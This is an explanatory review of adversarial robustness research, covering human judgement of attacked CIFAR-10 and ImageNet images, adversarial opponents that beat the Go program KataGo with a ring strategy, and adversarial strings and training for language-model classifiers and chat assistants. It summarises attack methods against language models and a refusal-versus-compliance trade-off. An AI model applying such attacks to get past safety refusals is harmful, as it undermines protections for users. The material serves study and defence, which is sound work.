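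Robust networks can share some errors with people and still see images differently. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident of a class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Real photographs of one class, used as a proxy for human perception, varied in about 20 or fewer. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones tended to produce images that varied in fewer dimensions, but even the most robust remained far above the figure for photographs.

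Salvatore and colleagues also say that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. The CIFAR-10 study suggests this is true of most attacked images, but not all.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* compared four robust ImageNet networks with 60 people. An image generator produced 1,008 pictures on which two networks confidently disagreed, and people chose between the two networks' answers. On pictures made to target it, each network matched people's choices about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of other participants predicted those choices 85% to 87% of the time. These pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so the result does not contradict the networks' benchmark scores, but it shows that people and robust networks can still place class boundaries very differently.

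### Attack limits based on human judgement

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing photographs from the benchmark if AutoAttack can make them invalid. This would bring the estimated human score closer to 100%, but a fixed list would favour the network used to create it. The record network got all 727 images on their list wrong, so removing them can only raise its score. Another network may have classified some of them correctly, in which case it would gain less.

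Another option is to score networks against the label that people give to the attacked image. The record network would then get credit for about 284 images on which most people made the same "mistake". This would raise its robust accuracy to about 76.5%, if people also agreed with it on the 7,371 images already counted as correct. This scoring would also penalise networks that ignore visible changes, but every new network would need a new human study, because an attack produces different images for each one.

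A smaller budget would make robustness easier to achieve and produce fewer invalid images, but it would exclude larger changes that leave the object clear. The right limit probably varies from image to image, since an aeroplane against a bright sky stays recognisable under larger changes than a deer in undergrowth.

Finding a better measure of distance is difficult in general. Tramèr and colleagues considered an ideal measure that always places images people assign to the same class closer together than images they assign to different classes. Such a measure would allow perfect classification of a new image by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. An imperfect measure could still improve on ℓ∞, but researchers would need to check it against people's judgments.

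Researchers have tried several ways to bring people into the process:

- *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) uses people's preferences between images to guide the attack, and reports that the search needs only a few rounds.
- *StyleAT* (2026), a study of face recognition, measured how accurately 181 people could compare attacked faces at several budgets. A benchmark could use such a curve to set its limit where human accuracy begins to fall.
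- *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people whether an image had been altered at all, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. A limit based on this question would be stricter, since people can notice noise on a picture of a cat and still see the cat.

A new limit would affect training as well as testing. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could be either a horse or a dog after the ten-step attack used in training, but the network is still trained to label it "horse". They suggest that such images could be removed from training too. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that when networks were trained with larger perturbation budgets, their labels matched people's less often on digits whose class had changed. Rotating and shifting the training digits improved the match, but at large budgets it was still worse than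 for an ordinary network.

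## Tests on Go programs and language models

Researchers can test Go programs and language models to see whether the gap between ordinary and worst-case performance exists outside image classification. Go also makes mistakes easier to identify. An altered photograph may no longer show its original class, but the rules of Go determine who has won, so a program that an attacker tricks into losing has made a real mistake. Neither Go programs nor language models have a standard limit on pixel changes, so researchers need substitutes for that limit and for clean and robust accuracy.

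| System | In place of clean accuracy | In place of robust accuracy | Limit on the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go program | strength against ordinary opponents | share of games won against an opponent trained to beat it | the rules of Go, and the compute spent on training that opponent |
| Text classifier | accuracy on unaltered text | accuracy after an attacker adds a short string | the length and position of the string |
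| Chat assistant | answering harmless requests | refusing harmful requests under attack | often only the length of the message |

### The attack on KataGo

KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when researchers attacked it, and it plays far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes it stronger.

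*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an opponent by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could run KataGo's network on any position, but had no access to its weights and could only make legal moves. It won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, after training with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. (A later estimate is 10%, apparently because it assumes a higher figure for KataGo's training.) Even when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, the opponent won 72% of games.

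Amateurs beat the adversarial opponent, but it beats the Go program KataGo by leading it to form a large ring of stones. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe until the opponent captures it. Human experts have learned to beat KataGo the same way.

High average strength therefore did not make Go programs robust, even though strength and robustness need not conflict in Go. Perfect play guarantees a minimum result against every opponent, however strong or strange, so *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes Go as having no fundamental trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. An imperfect program with limited training could still face a trade-off in practice.

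Tseng and colleagues also propose replacing the perturbation budget with the least compute needed to train an opponent that wins a given share of games against the program. At a 50% win rate, this measure can't exceed the compute used to train the program, since a copy of the program would win half its games against it. A successful attack gives only an upper limit on the measure, just as a successful attack on images gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

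### Three defences, including a new architecture

KataGo's developer tried the simplest defence first, starting a small share of KataGo's self-play games from positions based on the attack. By the end of 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained two new opponents. One won 65% of games at 4,096 visits with another version of the ring attack, and the other won 91% at 512 visits by exploiting a different weakness. The developer added positions from both, which cut their win rates to 3% and 0%. However, an opponent using a further ring attack won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

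For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The table shows the attackers' win rates. The earlier attacks, from the top row to the bottom, faced programs using 4,096, 300 and 512 visits.

| Defence | Earlier attack (%) | New attack, 4,096 visits (%) | New attack, 65,536 visits (%) |
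|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97 | – |
| Positions from known attacks | 3 | 75 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3 | 59 | 42 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5 | – | 78 |

The first two defences helped somewhat. After nine rounds, the winning attack took 26% as much compute as training the defended program, compared with 10% for the undefended one. A separately trained attack took 5% as much compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but 4% at 4,096. Extending the defence would take a lot of compute, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

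The nine rounds also seem to have weakened the program in ordinary play. With equal search, the defended program lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it started from, a difference of about 115 Elo points. Some of that difference may have arisen because Tseng and colleagues switched off several of KataGo's usual training features to simplify their code. KataGo's developer used far fewer attack positions, and KataGo kept getting stronger.

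KataGo's developer had suggested that convolution leads a network to judge groups of stones by a local rule that fails for large groups. A vision transformer might have avoided this problem, because attention can relate distant points on the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch on its own games and estimated that it reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original opponent still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without any new training. Even that small share is high for a program this strong, which should hardly ever lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat. After further training against the transformer, the opponent won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

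The weakness can therefore occur without convolution. The result doesn't show that transformers are less robust, because this transformer trained for 563 GPU-days, compared with about 21,700 for KataGo. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against an opponent that reasons as it does may never explore the positions that expose it. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other architecture would solve the problem. On images, replacing convolution with attention made little difference to robust accuracy when both kinds of network were trained the same way.

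Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, got a more encouraging result with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. They trained this mixed network and a convolutional network on the same million games between strong human players, then had both play the original opponent from 24 openings that already contained a ring. The opponent beat the convolutional network in 70.44% of games and the mixed network in 23.91%. The mixed network was also stronger in ordinary play, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional network.

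Both networks had the same training data, so this is good evidence that architecture affects how well a network recognises the ring. It is weak evidence of robustness, because the opponent had learned to beat KataGo and had not trained against either network. Tseng and colleagues' pure transformer also did well against that opponent until they trained the opponent further.

### Language models as classifiers

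In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers, which makes success and failure easy to count. They used Pythia models, which ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and newer Qwen2.5 models. The six tasks included detecting spam, judging whether a film review was positive, and choosing the less harmful of two assistant replies. The attacks added a short string of mostly meaningless text, usually at the end of the input.

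They report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified examples that the model gets wrong after the attack. It converts directly to robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

If a model has 99% clean accuracy and attacks succeed on 5% of the inputs it classifies correctly, its robust accuracy is about 94%, a gap of 5 points. For the record CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeed on 21% of the images it classifies correctly.

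Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked much more reliably. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 new examples using the current model, then trained it on a mixture of 1,000 clean and attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute overall, because each round used more.

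Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose during this training, unlike in most experiments on images. However, each test used 500 examples, so it could miss a small loss. The standard error is about one percentage point at 95% accuracy and about two at 70%.

The 5% figure also depends on how long the attacker searches, because attack success rose smoothly with compute. For every model size Howe and colleagues tested, the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, and they suggest that attacking large enough models could eventually take more compute than defending them. They are extrapolating from classifiers, though the few chat models they tested behaved similarly.

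### The cost in refused requests

A chat assistant could resist every attack by refusing every request, much as a classifier that labels every picture "cat" has no gap between robust and clean accuracy. The loss in usefulness would then appear as refusals of harmless requests.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that disables the internal patterns a model uses to refuse, then trains it to refuse harmful requests without them. Repeating these steps can teach the model to refuse indiscriminately. To guard against this, the training data combine 5,000 harmful prompts with 4,500 ordinary ones and 200 that sound harmful but are safe, and a weight in the loss, similar in role to β in TRADES, balances safety against usefulness.

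*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) instead trains a language model against an attacker model, an approach similar to the nine rounds in Go. The resulting model resisted several established adaptive attacks significantly better than the baselines, especially attacks written in readable language.

Refusing too much and complying too much seem to be separate problems in existing models. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found a correlation of −0.032 between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests, while several almost never complied with harmful ones. An assistant evidently doesn't have to refuse many harmless requests to be safe.

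However, a comparison of different models can hide a trade-off within each one. Better training can improve both measures at once, as it did on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, even if each developer still has to trade one for the other. With only 21 models, the data are also compatible with a true correlation from about −0.46 to +0.41. Measuring directly how much adversarial training worsens an assistant's responses to harmless requests would require testing the same assistant before and after that training.

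### Will a "robustness tax" persist?

In March 2023 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff also worked on the Go and language-model experiments, published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. The paper argues that robustness brings a lasting loss of capability, which it calls a "robustness tax". One of its examples is a leading certified defence from 2022 with 84% clean accuracy on ImageNet, which ordinary models had reached four years earlier. If robustness always reduces capability, the most capable systems at any time are likely to be among the more vulnerable ones, because their developers have not given up capability for robustness.

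A developer could still build a system that is more capable than necessary and accept the performance lost by making it robust, or new methods could reduce that loss. The essay gives a subjective probability of 20% that researchers will solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, 45% that they will solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never will. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe.

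The opposing view is that many attacks exploit incompetence, which should decrease as systems improve. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concedes much of this: greater capability often improves robustness, and pre-training makes image classifiers more robust. Tests on KataGo also offer some support, since raising its search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut one ring attack's win rate against the late-2023 version from 65% to 27%.

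These two views are compatible because a tax is a difference between robust and ordinary systems built at the same time, whereas the reply is about how systems change over the years. The loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has shrunk but not disappeared, and the later language-model experiments found almost no loss. The evidence is stronger against the idea that greater capability will be enough to make systems robust. KataGo was far better than any human and still lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat, and larger language models were not consistently harder to attack until they had adversarial training.

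### How far the results carry over

A defence learned against one attack is more likely to work against others when attackers have a narrow range of options. Image classifiers trained against PGD usually lose only a few more percentage points of accuracy under AutoAttack than under PGD, since both attacks search the same small region around each image. Go allows far more varied strategies, and each new attacker found a strategy that the defended program had not learned to handle.

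Adversarial training gave the language-model classifiers partial protection against new attacks. Training against one attack also protected them against a weaker one that added text in the same place. When the attacker moved the string to 90% of the way through the text, the larger models kept most of their robustness, but no model reliably resisted a string at the beginning. A low attack success rate at one position is therefore weak evidence of robustness to an attacker who can insert text anywhere.

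The loss of clean accuracy is probably the image result that carries over least. An image attacker changes the same pixel values that the classifier needs, so the classifier may have to give up useful evidence to resist the attack. In the text experiments, the attacker added a string but left the original message intact, so a classifier that learned to ignore the string would lose no accuracy on clean text. If the attacker could reword the message, the problem would be much closer to the one in images.
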